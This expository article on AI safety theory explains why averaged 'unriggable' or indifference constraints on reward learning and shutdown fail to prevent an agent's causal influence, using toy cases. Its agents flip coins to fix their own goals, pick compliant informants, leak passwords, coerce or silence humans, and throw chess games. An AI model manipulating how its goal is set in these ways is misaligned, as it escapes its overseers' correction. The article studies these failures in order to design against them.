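# Why constraints on an agent's expectations fail to constrain its causal influence

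## What is the difference between fixing an expectation and preventing an influence?

An expectation constraint requires some probability-weighted average in an artificial agent's calculations to meet a certain condition. Researchers in AI safety have proposed several since 2010, mostly to keep an agent from interfering with its own off switch or with the process by which people tell it its goal. The reasoning is that an agent that gains nothing on average from interfering has no motive to interfere. But an agent has causal influence over something if that thing would have been different had the agent acted differently, and this can be true in many individual cases even if the average stays the same.

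### Agents, policies and averages

The agents in this literature are idealised. Each has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and takes the course of action with the highest expected utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the usual definition of expected utility as the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state of the world that leads to it. For example, a 1/4 chance of utility 8 and a 3/4 chance of utility 0 give an expected utility of 2. Saying that such an agent "prefers" one option to another means that the first has higher expected utility. Many papers use "reward" where others use "utility", and the two words are interchangeable here.

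An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions given what it has observed so far. A history is the full sequence of actions and observations. Once the policy and the environment are in place, every history has a probability, and so every quantity that depends on the history has an expectation under that policy. For a quantity Q and a policy π:

E[Q; π] = the sum, over all complete histories h, of P(h | π) × Q(h)

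The same approach works for events. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, represent an event by an indicator variable, which equals 1 in histories where the event happens, 0 in histories where it does not, and something in between if the history leaves the question open. The expectation of this variable is the probability of the event.

The running example is a robot at a concert venue that hands out wristbands marked "18 and over" at the door and serves drinks later in the evening. Half the attendees are old enough, appearances are right two times in three, and a human rechecks one attendee in a hundred and penalises the robot for mistakes. If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, an attendee ends up with one with probability 1/2. If it gives them to everybody, the probability rises to 199/200, so the probability depends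 on the robot's policy. If the robot also earns reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, the second policy earns more, with an expected reward of 0.99 per attendee against roughly 0.50, so the robot hands wristbands to teenagers. Expectation constraints can stop the robot from pushing up the probability in this way.

### Observing and intervening

Probabilities and averages leave open what causes what. Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, in *Causality: a brief introduction*, explain the difference with a garden. It rains with probability 30%. The sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and only then. The grass turns green if it rains or if the sprinkler runs. A causal graph of the garden has three nodes and three arrows:

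rain → sprinkler, rain → grass, sprinkler → grass

An arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second under at least one fixed setting of the remaining variables. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and a variable can influence only the variables it reaches along such a path. For example, the sprinkler can affect the grass, but not the reverse.

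Suppose a neighbour sees that the sprinkler is off. He can infer with certainty that it is raining and that the grass will therefore be green. If he instead shuts the sprinkler off himself, he learns nothing about the weather. The probability of rain is still 30%, so the probability of green grass is also 30%. In symbols, P(green | off) = 1 but P(green | do(off)) = 0.3, where "do" marks an intervention, meaning that someone sets the variable from outside instead of observing its value. Gutmann (2025), in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, uses the term "graph surgery" for the step that produces the second number. This step removes all the arrows that point into the variable being set and leaves the arrows that point out. Here it removes the arrow from rain to sprinkler, so the state of the sprinkler gives no information about the rain.

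The joint probabilities alone don't determine that 0.3. Hammond and colleagues point out that the same table of probabilities for sprinkler and grass fits both a graph with an arrow from sprinkler to grass and one with the arrow reversed, but the two graphs imply different results when somebody turns the sprinkler on. Poole and Mackworth, in *Foundations of Computational Agents*, make the general point that a probability distribution is "not enough information to determine the consequences of actions".

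The gap persists when the graph contains an agent. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and its utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes in its definition that such a diagram and a policy together yield a joint probability distribution over all the variables. *Agent Incentives* (2021) contains pairs of diagrams that yield the same distribution under every policy, but only one diagram in each pair represents the agent's incentives correctly. The distributions under all policies can therefore leave out part of the causal structure.

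### Three requirements on averages and one on paths

Expectation constraints come in three forms.

One form of constraint requires the expected value of Q, the quantity the designer wants to protect, to be the same under every policy. E[Q; π] must equal E[Q; π′] for any two policies π and π′, from every point in the history onward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) applies this constraint to agents that must learn their own reward function, and calls a learning process that satisfies it "unriggable". An agent cannot push an unriggable process, on average, toward whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. The wristband event violates this constraint because its probability moves from 1/2 to 199/200 when the policy changes.

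The designer can also make two expected utilities equal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, compares the agent's expected utility with and without some event, and adds the difference to one side. Say an agent expects 10 if nobody presses its shutdown button and 2 if somebody does. The designer adds 8 to the utility of every outcome with a press. The agent now expects 10 either way, so changing only the probability of a press doesn't change its overall expected utility.

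The remaining form fixes a probability in the agent's calculations, even if the agent's actions change the real probability. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely they are to run for a short time or a long one. They behave as if they were certain that they could not affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. An agent that treats an event as impossible is the extreme case, because it fixes the probability at zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, if such an agent cannot in fact shift the event's probability, it behaves exactly like an agent with correct beliefs that receives a constant reward whenever the event occurs, so adjusting an agent's probabilities can have the same effect as adjusting its utilities.

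In the causal alternative, the designer picks a variable to protect and requires that the causal graph have no directed path to it from the agent's action. Armstrong and colleagues apply this to reward learning. They call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the true reward function depends on the environment and is not downstream of the policy, so the agent can only learn what it is.

If no causal path runs from the agent's policy to the protected variable, changing the policy does not change the variable in any case, so its average is the same under every policy. But a constant average does not show that there is no path, because the agent may be raising the variable in some cases and lowering it equally in others.

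### A robot that flips a coin for its own goal

Armstrong's *Rigged reward learning* gives an example with a switch and a coin, in a version he credits to Jessica Taylor. The switch determines whether a household robot's goal is tidying or cooking. A human will arrive in an hour and set it. As far as the robot can tell, the human is equally likely to choose either goal.

The robot's crudest option is to secure the goal that yields more reward by setting the switch itself or persuading the human. If cooking yields more, this raises the probability of the cooking goal from 1/2 to 1. A rule that the average must not depend on the policy is useful because it forbids this.

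But the robot can also flip a fair coin now and set the switch accordingly. Suppose the robot has eight hours, an hour of work on its final goal earns one unit of reward whichever goal that is, and the switch stays where the coin put it. There are four equally likely combinations of what the human wanted and how the coin landed. The robot ends up cooking in two of them, so the probability of cooking is still 1/2. The robot's goal matches the human's wish in only two of the four.

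| | Robot waits for the human | Robot flips its own coin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the goal is cooking | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that the goal matches the human's wish | 1 | 1/2 |
| Reward the robot expects | 7 | 8 |
| Hours of work the human wanted, on average | 7 | 4 |

Only the top row matters for the expectation constraint, and its two entries are identical. The robot takes the coin because it then knows its goal an hour sooner and can spend that hour on it. It would still take the coin if it could spend the waiting time cooking or tidying on a guess, because an hour of guessing is worth half a unit, which raises the reward for waiting to only 7.5, compared with 8 for taking the coin. The robot gains that remaining half unit by giving up three and a half hours of the work the human wanted.

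What drives the choice is the value of being sure. With these figures, a robot that knows its goal from the start can expect 8. One that stays at even odds all day can expect 4, since whatever it does is wrong half the time. *Rigged reward learning* plots this gap and identifies it as the incentive to learn, and the same gap is the incentive to randomise. The robot's total goes up when its uncertainty ends, and it makes no difference to the total whether a person's answer ended it or a coin did. (Were there some chore that counted fully toward both goals, certainty would be worth nothing and the coin would have no appeal.)

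This all depends on what counts as evidence about the goal. Armstrong's *Uninfluenceable learning agents* treats the same choice, wait or randomise, as a small decision problem with two candidate learning processes. The first counts only the human's answer as evidence, while the second also counts the coin's result. Under the first process, a robot that flips the coin has learned nothing and is still at even odds about its goal, so it has no reason to flip. It gains the extra hour only under the second.

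On a causal graph of the robot's situation, one arrow runs to the switch from the human's wish and another from the robot's action. Flipping the coin is an intervention on the switch, in the same sense as the neighbour climbing the fence, because it cuts the arrow from the wish. Afterwards, the position of the switch gives no information about what the human wanted. The causal requirement would have ruled out the coin from the beginning, because a path runs from the robot's action to its goal. In *Reward function learning: the value function*, Armstrong illustrates the difference with a list on which an agent looks up what is right. Looking it up is learning if the list is read-only, but not if the agent can also write on it. He notes that the change is easy to miss in practice.

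### Why designers turned to averages

An expectation constraint can be imposed on a reward that nobody fully understands. Armstrong's 2010 paper opens with an AI whose motives are obscure and a guard with a finger on a detonator. Setting the utility of destruction equal to the utility of defecting would make the AI indifferent to the explosion, but this requires knowing the utility of defecting, and anyone who knew it would set it to zero or lower instead. Balancing the two averages requires only access to the utility function and the ability to change it. Armstrong and O'Rourke claim the same advantage for indifference methods in general, and add that the indifference would persist in an agent far more capable than its controllers.

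Thornley argues that a condition on how an agent treats shorter and longer runs should be easier to instil than a training target that rules out resisting shutdown, because the condition doesn't have to capture much about human preferences. The training target does, since it has to distinguish an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, which is resistance, from one that avoids it by satisfying the user, which is not. Methods outside these three forms also aim to work whatever the agent's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a design for agents that accept changes to their goals, which "can be applied to any goal", whereas an earlier result on off switches holds only if the agent is already trying to serve a human's utility.

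Meeting the causal requirement takes more knowledge, because someone has to specify which variables matter and how they affect one another. In the robot's case, they also have to tie the reward to the human's wish rather than to the switch. Armstrong concedes that many learning processes are hard to protect from manipulation, especially those that rely on human feedback, where what people tell the agent depends on what it has done.

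## How can an agent whose updates are unbiased still manipulate what it learns?

An agent that learns its reward function while it acts can affect its teachers before it has finished learning. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways such an agent could get the answers that suit it. It could pick whom to ask, wait until they were tired, phrase the question ambiguously, bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, the agent only has to choose whom to ask. The world contains 100 people named Harry, who all tell the agent to bake cakes, and one Gertrude, who tells it to cause deaths. Causing deaths is easier for this agent than baking, so it does best by finding Gertrude.

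If the agent's updates were unbiased, it would have no reason to look for Gertrude. But like the robot with the coin, it could still gain from tampering that left the average unchanged.

### Cake or death

In Armstrong's standard example, an agent thinks it is equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before it starts, it can ask a human which is right. Each cake counts for 1 under the cake utility, and each death counts for 1 under the death utility.

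Suppose the agent judges everything by its present, evenly split values. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. *Cake or death* calls this the naive version of the problem and traces it to a small error in the formula, which makes the probability that a utility function is correct depend on the agent's evidence and action instead of the world the agent ends up in. Once this is corrected, the agent judges each outcome by the values it will hold at that point. The cake then counts for 1 and the three deaths for 3, so asking is worth 2 on average, and the agent asks.

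But the agent may have worked out in advance that the human will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, and causing three deaths has an expected utility of 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so the agent would give up almost 1.5 units of utility to have the human confirm the answer. In both cases, the agent can predict how asking would change its values, and it seeks or avoids that change depending on which gives it more expected utility.

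### From beliefs to values

Ordinary beliefs don't move predictably in this way. The LessWrong post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule its name: before seeing the evidence, a consistent reasoner must expect its later probability to equal its present one. For a hypothesis h and an observation o that may or may not occur:

P(h) = P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not o) × P(not o)

The post's example is the witch trial, in which running away counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt and so did staying, because the devil must have detained her. Say a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that she is guilty and a 50% chance that she will run. If running would raise the probability of guilt to 30%, then staying must lower it to 10%. The judge can expect his estimate to change, but not to rise on average.

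Armstrong wanted the same rule for values. He writes C(u) for the statement that utility function u is the correct one, and requires that for every u and every action a:

E[P(C(u)) | a] = P(C(u))

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that satisfies it can ask a question that takes its confidence in cake from 50% to either 0% or 100%, provided it considers the two answers equally likely. If it already knows the answer will be "cake", it must value cake now, whether or not it asks. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* restates the condition as a comparison between any two actions, since doing nothing is an action too. Ryan Carey noted in a comment on Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016) that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same condition as "Weak Desire Reflection".

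An agent that updates by Bayes's rule would satisfy this condition automatically if its actions could not change which utility function is correct. In these examples they can, because the designer has defined the correct utility as whatever the human says. The discussion under the ultrasophisticated post compares this to a child who believes that taking a cookie becomes wrong once his mother says so. His beliefs about the world are all accurate, and he knows what she would say, so he takes the cookie without asking.

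Designers have a practical reason to choose such definitions. According to a comment on *Proper value learning through indifference*, telling an early AI to follow the value of an input field that its programmers control is much easier than defining a true utility function that the AI cannot affect. But the AI may be able to change what goes into the field.

### The formal condition

Armstrong and colleagues turned the requirement into a definition. Their reward-function learning process gives a probability P(R | h) to each candidate reward function R for every complete history h. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers: half of one plus half of another is a reward function that pays half of what each would pay. So every complete history has an expected reward function:

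e(h) = the sum, over all candidates R, of P(R | h) × R

In an unriggable process, e(h) has the same average under every policy, from every partial history onward. Any other process is riggable.

An unriggable process makes the expected reward function a martingale, which means that it changes as information comes in but its expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Because the average doesn't depend on the policy, each partial history has a single expected reward function, so e can be defined for partial histories as well. Averaging over everything still to come gives the same result as averaging over what follows each possible next observation and then averaging over those observations. So whatever action the agent takes next, the average of e after the next observation equals e now.

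The agent can still decide how much it learns. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a coin that has already been tossed determines the goal, and the agent can choose whether to look at it. If it looks, the probability of the "heads" goal goes to 0 or 1, and the remaining variance is 0. If it doesn't, the probability stays at 1/2 and the variance stays at 1/4, the maximum. The expected probability is 1/2 in both cases.

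In the paper's running example, a child asks either their mother or their father what career to pursue, and the answer determines whether the banker or the doctor reward function applies. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because banking is easier to succeed at.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother gives the banker reward function, and asking the father gives the doctor one. The expected reward function depends entirely on whom the child asks, so the process is riggable. The child asks the mother and gets a reward of 10. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning, since the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

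Now suppose the child has no idea what either parent thinks, and gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of answers. Each parent is then equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Whichever parent the child asks, the expected reward function is half banker and half doctor, worth 5.5, so the process is unriggable.

The rule for turning answers into goals is the same in both cases, and only the child's beliefs about the parents differ. A process can therefore be unriggable for an ignorant agent and riggable for a better-informed one. If the child knew from the start that the father favours medicine, asking him would be worth 1 and asking the mother would still be worth 5.5. This dependence on the agent's beliefs is a serious limitation for a capable agent, which may be good at predicting what people will tell it.

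A designer can also easily write a riggable rule by accident. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the secret part of an online forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it judges by whether they know the password. If it can only check passwords or send a fixed message asking for one, it can't rig anything. Once it can send any message, its best policy is to tell every user the password and then admit them all. The post classes this as wireheading, the general term for an agent taking over its own source of reward.

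*Learning and manipulating learning* describes a case that looks even more like careful inquiry. An agent meets two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. It must work out which is which, wait until it is 99% sure, and then accept the honest guard's answer about whether humans prefer cake or death. At 98%, the agent sees that the honest guard will probably say "cake", but that death would be easier to produce. So it stops investigating, or takes its time and forces that guard to say "death" before it becomes any surer. A rule of asking one guard at random straight away and accepting the answer would have been sound in the formal sense, even though the agent would accept the liar's answer half the time.

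### What unriggability guarantees

Suppose that asking the mother now costs the child 1 unit of reward, whichever career the child ends up wanting.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to the banker function | 9 | 10 |
| Reward according to the doctor function | 0 | 1 |
| What the child expects if it knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 9 | 1 |
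| What the child expects if all four combinations are equally likely | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Both reward functions favour asking the father. But the child who knows what the parents will say would get a banker reward of 9 by asking the mother and a doctor reward of 1 by asking the father, so it asks the mother despite the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means choosing a policy that is sure to do worse than some other policy under every reward function the agent might learn. The child who considers all four combinations equally likely can't get itself a better goal this way, so it asks the father.

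Armstrong and colleagues prove in general that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty, meaning that no other policy is sure to beat it under every candidate reward function. Suppose policy A were sure to beat policy B in this way. Then for each candidate there is a number between B's best possible result and A's worst. A's expected reward is higher than the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each candidate is, and B's is lower. Unriggability makes this average the same for both policies, so A has the higher expected reward and B cannot be the best policy.

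They also prove a kind of converse. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another in a way that preserves averages, and leaves the rest of the learning process alone. A process is riggable if and only if, under some relabelling, the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. In the example of the parents, before the penalty, the child who knew the answers rigged the process but sacrificed nothing, because each reward function gave the same reward whichever parent the child asked. The penalty, which subtracts 1 from both functions whenever the child asks the mother, is a relabelling, and it is enough to produce the sacrifice.

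The theorem shows that nothing in the structure of a riggable process prevents the sacrifice, so whether it occurs depends on the candidate rewards. It doesn't show that every riggable agent will behave this badly with its actual reward functions, because the relabelled functions may be ones that no designer would use.

The guarantee also applies to processes that nobody would want. Armstrong and colleagues give an algebraic recipe for making any process unriggable: pick a default policy, and whenever an action would shift the expected reward function, add a correction that shifts it back. Take a child who can either settle on banking without asking, which is the default, or ask a parent who is equally likely to give either answer. Asking would move the expected goal from all banker to half banker and half doctor. The correction therefore adds half of the banker function and subtracts half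 of the doctor function:

- If the parent answers "banker", the child's new goal is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor.
- If the parent answers "doctor", the child's new goal is 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor.

The average is again exactly the banker function, so the process is unriggable. But neither of the resulting goals is one that a parent suggested. A child whose parent recommends banking now loses reward for doing well as a doctor, and one whose parent recommends medicine only half wants to follow the advice.

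### The chess player who changes sides

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the manipulation that unbiased updates still allow with an agent that is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. If the coin lands tails, the agent plays black and its reward is 1 minus the value of the white function, so, leaving draws aside, it gets 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two reward functions, which doesn't affect which side it plays.

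| Coin | Side the agent plays | Its goal without the swap | Its goal with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | White | White wins | Black wins |
| Tails | Black | Black wins | White wins |

Each goal appears once in each of the last two columns. The agent will want white to win with probability 1/2 whether it leaves things alone, where this happens on heads, or swaps, where it happens on tails. The same is true for black. The goal is settled after the flip, so the condition cannot fail later and the process is unriggable.

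The agent still swaps, because doing so raises its expected reward against an equally good player from about 1/2 to nearly 1. Without the swap it has to win, but with the swap it only has to lose, which it can do by giving away its pieces. The average contains no information about which side the agent is playing when it has each goal.

The guarantee against sacrificing reward doesn't rule out any policy here. The white and black reward functions always add up to 1, so a policy that does better than another under one function does worse under the other, and no policy can be worse under both.

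Something similar can happen when an agent learns from people's answers. In his 2016 post, Armstrong imagines an agent that considers two utility functions equally likely and will update on what humans say. It could ask them casually, ask them emphatically or not ask at all. It could also build a robot that rewires the humans to give one of the two answers at random, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to say the opposite. All of these options conserve expected ethics. The robot that reverses the answers works like the swap in the chess example.

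Being unriggable is a weaker condition than being uninfluenceable, but the two are easily confused. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that Armstrong and colleagues call a process "uninfluenceable" if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, but that is their definition of "unriggable". The chess player's process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, because the player's own choice helps determine its goal.

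### A condition for every fact

Armstrong had earlier found a related gap in statements that mix facts with values. In *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, the agent has one attempt at either a cake or a death. One task is easy and always succeeds, while the other is hard and succeeds one time in ten. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it thinks both goals are equally likely to be right. If it picks a task at random, it will succeed with probability 0.55, and since each goal has half the weight, its expected utility is 0.275.

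Then the agent overhears someone it trusts say that the right goal is the hard one. This gives it no reason to favour cake over death, so both probabilities stay at 1/2. But whatever else it learns, it now can't expect more than 0.1, because the goal that counts is the one it will probably fail at. It would have done better to avoid the speaker or silence him. Conservation of expected ethics doesn't prevent it from doing either, since the probabilities are 1/2 whether or not it hears him.

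To deal with such cases, Armstrong strengthened the condition in the 2015 paper. The probabilities must be unaffected by the agent's action on average, and also given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

The earlier post limits a similar requirement to facts that don't depend on the action, such as which task is hard. If cake is the hard task, an agent that hears the sentence becomes certain that cake is right, while one that avoids hearing it still gives cake a probability of 1/2. The stronger condition rules out this difference. An agent that knows it would hear the sentence must act as if the sentence were already true, so it gains nothing by silencing the speaker.

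The same condition would rule out the chess swap. If the coin lands heads, the probability that the agent wants white to win is 1 without the swap and 0 with it. The condition would also rule out the example in which the parents' four combinations of answers are equally likely. If the mother favours banking and the father favours medicine, the child's goal still depends on which parent it asks.

Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger condition. He also suspected that the condition might be too strict to be useful, and that designers would have to restrict the facts it covers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a similar trade-off for AI systems that can change people's preferences. It compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system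 too risk-averse to be practical.

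## What would put the learned goal outside the agent's reach?

An agent cannot choose its own goal if the goal was already a fact about the world before the agent did anything. The agent may discover that fact early, late or never, but can't change it. Armstrong and colleagues call a reward-function learning process with this property uninfluenceable. Turning a goal into such a fact is hard, and so is knowing whether one has succeeded.

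### Two causal graphs

In both kinds of process, the agent's policy produces the actions and the environment produces the observations, and together these make up the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment.

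In an ordinary learning process, the reward function depends on the history:

policy → history → reward function, and environment → history

In an uninfluenceable process, it depends directly on the environment:

policy → history, and environment → history, and environment → reward function

In the ordinary graph, a directed path runs from the policy to the reward function. In the other graph, the arrows from the policy stop at the history, which serves only as evidence about the environment. The agent infers its reward function R in two steps, from the history h to the environment μ and from the environment to R:

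P(R | h) = the sum, over all environments μ, of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The last factor is an ordinary Bayesian probability. P(R | μ) is a fixed table that lists, for each environment, how likely each reward function is to be the right one. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some such table reproduces its results for every complete history.

Suppose the child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor has parents who always agree. The child thinks they are as likely to both say "banker" as to both say "doctor". The table assigns the banker reward function to one environment and the doctor reward function to the other. Whichever parent the child asks, it only learns which environment it is in.

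### Why the goal cannot drift, and why the reverse fails

The formula also shows why an uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Under a policy π, the expected final probability of R is

the sum, over all histories h, of P(h | π) × [the sum, over all μ, of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)]

The order of the two sums can be reversed. Each table entry P(R | μ) is then multiplied by the average, over all histories, of the agent's later probability for μ. By the conservation of expected evidence, that average equals the agent's present probability for μ. So the whole expression reduces to

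the sum, over all μ, of P(R | μ) × P(μ)

and the policy has dropped out. The same argument works from any partial history onward, with the agent's probabilities at that point in place of the prior.

The reverse does not hold. If the child considers all four combinations of answers equally likely, the process is unriggable, but Armstrong and colleagues show by contradiction that no table can reproduce it. Their proof uses the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

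- If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", two environments remain, equally likely: this one and the one in which both parents say "banker". The child is now certain that the banker function is right. An average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both equal 1, so the table must give the banker function probability 1 in this environment.
- If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", this environment and the one in which both say "doctor" remain. The child is now certain of the doctor function, so by the same reasoning the table must give the doctor function probability 1 here.

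Both entries can't be 1. When the parents disagree, there is no fact about which career is right until the child picks a parent.

### A twin with the same behaviour

Even so, Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of environments, that has the same probability of each observation after each history and action, and the same expected reward function after every complete history. An agent's expected reward depends only on these two things, so the same policies are optimal under both processes.

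For the child with four equally likely combinations, one such twin uses the following table:

| Mother's answer | Father's answer | Reward function in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Banker | Doctor | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Doctor | Banker | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Doctor | Doctor | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

If the mother says "banker", the child is in one of the top two rows. The average of those two rows is exactly the banker function, as in the original process. The averages for the other three histories also match the original process.

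The table comes from a general recipe. It starts with the reward function the child initially expects, which is half banker and half doctor. For each parent, it then adds the shift that the parent's answer would cause, whether or not the child asks that parent. A "banker" answer adds half of the banker function and subtracts half of the doctor function, and a "doctor" answer does the opposite. The child hears only one answer, but the shift from the other parent averages to zero because the process is unriggable, so including it does no harm.

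The twin is not unique. Another table that works assigns twice the banker function when both parents say "banker", twice the doctor function when both say "doctor", and zero when they disagree. Taken literally, this table gives a child whose parents disagree no reason to do anything. The child would still behave exactly as before, because it never learns that its parents disagree.

If the child does learn this, the recipe needs impossible environments. Armstrong and colleagues consider a version in which the parents write down their answers, the child picks a parent, and both answers are then revealed. The child then knows everything about the environment, and the table above no longer fits. The theorem still holds, but only after they add twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. These cancel out in the probabilities, so the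 observations remain as likely as before.

### Two models of one coin

The theorem also applies to the chess player that swaps its two goals before the coin flip so that it only has to lose. With or without the swap, it plays white on heads and black on tails.

The ordinary model of the coin has two equally likely environments. The coin lands heads in one and tails in the other, whatever the agent does. The linked model also has two equally likely environments, but in each the result depends on the agent's action. In environment A, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the goals alone and tails if it swaps them. In environment B, these results are reversed.

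| History | Goal the agent ends up with | Environment in the ordinary model | Environment in the linked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the goals alone, heads | White wins | Heads | A |
| Leaves the goals alone, tails | Black wins | Tails | B |
| Swaps the goals, heads | Black wins | Heads | B |
| Swaps the goals, tails | White wins | Tails | A |

In the ordinary model, either goal can occur in each of the environments "heads" and "tails", so no table can assign a single goal to each environment. The process is therefore influenceable, and the swap is manipulation. In the linked model, A always goes with white and B with black. The environment determines the goal from the start, and the agent learns it from the coin whether or not it swaps.

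The linked model also explains the swap differently, as a change in the agent's side but not its goal. An agent in environment A has wanted white to win all along. By "swapping", it makes the coin land tails, so it plays black and loses on purpose. The moves on the board are the same as in the ordinary model.

No experiment on actions and outcomes can tell the two models apart. In both, heads has probability 1/2 whether the agent leaves the goals alone or swaps them. The models differ in how the coin would have landed if the agent had taken the other action. Playing more games would not help, because each game shows only how the coin landed after the action the agent took.

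Anyone who knows about coins will choose the ordinary model, because changing a line of the agent's code doesn't affect the coin. That is causal knowledge, which the probabilities don't provide. Armstrong and colleagues describe the two properties as equivalent when the set of possible environments is rich enough. The equivalence holds mathematically, but it doesn't help a designer, because the chess player loses on purpose in either case. A proof that a process is uninfluenceable is useful only if the environments in the proof could exist.

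### When new information arrives

Armstrong pointed out in 2021 that the two properties differ once the agent can learn something extra before it acts. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and now thinks she will say "banker" with probability 0.9. If the parents' answers are independent, asking the father still leads to the banker function only half the time, so the process has become riggable.

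If the parents always agree, the diary is evidence about both of them. The child expects "banker" with probability 0.9 whichever parent it asks, so it can't gain by choosing between them. The two answers have a common cause, so new evidence changes both probabilities equally. In the other case, the two answers had equal probabilities only because the child happened to know equally little about each parent.

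The definition of unriggable already covers this, because it applies after every partial history. If finding the diary was always possible, the process with independent parents was never unriggable, but a designer who overlooked the diary would have thought it was unriggable.

The same kind of evidence would distinguish the two coins. Suppose that before acting, the agent sees a hint that heads is 80% likely if it leaves the goals alone. In the ordinary model, heads is also 80% likely if it swaps them, so swapping lowers the probability of the white goal from 80% to 20%. In the linked model, heads is only 20% likely if it swaps, so the white goal has an 80% probability either way. Someone who recorded the hints along with the actions and results could tell which model was correct.

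### The reward that would have been written

Armstrong and colleagues also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with a reward written on a note in an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward that somebody wrote an hour ago, it can't influence that reward. If it must maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write one itself. But its designers can instead tell it to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if they hadn't turned it on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

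Formally, the designer picks a default policy π₀, such as doing nothing, and builds the table from it:

P(R | μ) = the sum, over all complete histories h, of P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h)

Here P(R | h) comes from the original learning process, which may be riggable. For each environment, the formula gives the conclusion the process would have reached if the agent had followed the default. The agent uses its real observations only to estimate which environment it is in. If the household robot's default is to wait for the human, its goal is whatever the human would have chosen, and tossing its own coin gives it no evidence about that choice.

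The construction depends on how the chess player's coin would have landed if the agent had acted differently, which experiments could not establish. Suppose the default is to leave the goals alone, but the agent swaps them and the coin lands heads. In the ordinary model, the coin would have landed heads anyway, so the right goal is for white to win. In the linked model, it would have landed tails, so the right goal is for black to win. The designer gets the intended result only if the agent has the right causal model.

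According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the mechanisms that produce the reward function must be learnable and must work the same way in the actual world and the hypothetical one. The paper also notes that an agent with an uninfluenceable goal still has an incentive to learn the goal sooner, and might forcefully interrogate its user to do so. The definition doesn't forbid this, because the interrogation wouldn't change the goal.

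### The parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a small four-by-three grid. The agent starts with the father one square to the west, the mother two squares to the east, money directly to the north and a stethoscope directly to the south. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. The agent gets a parent's answer by entering that parent's square, and only the first answer counts. An agent that hasn't asked either parent values the two functions equally.

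The experiment compared a standard agent, which uses this learning process as it stands, with a counterfactual agent, whose default policy is to walk east to the mother. The right career for the counterfactual agent is therefore whatever the mother would say. The experiment also scored both agents by that criterion. Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error. The experiment ran each set-up 1,000 times, and the values below are for the best policies.

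| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both will agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

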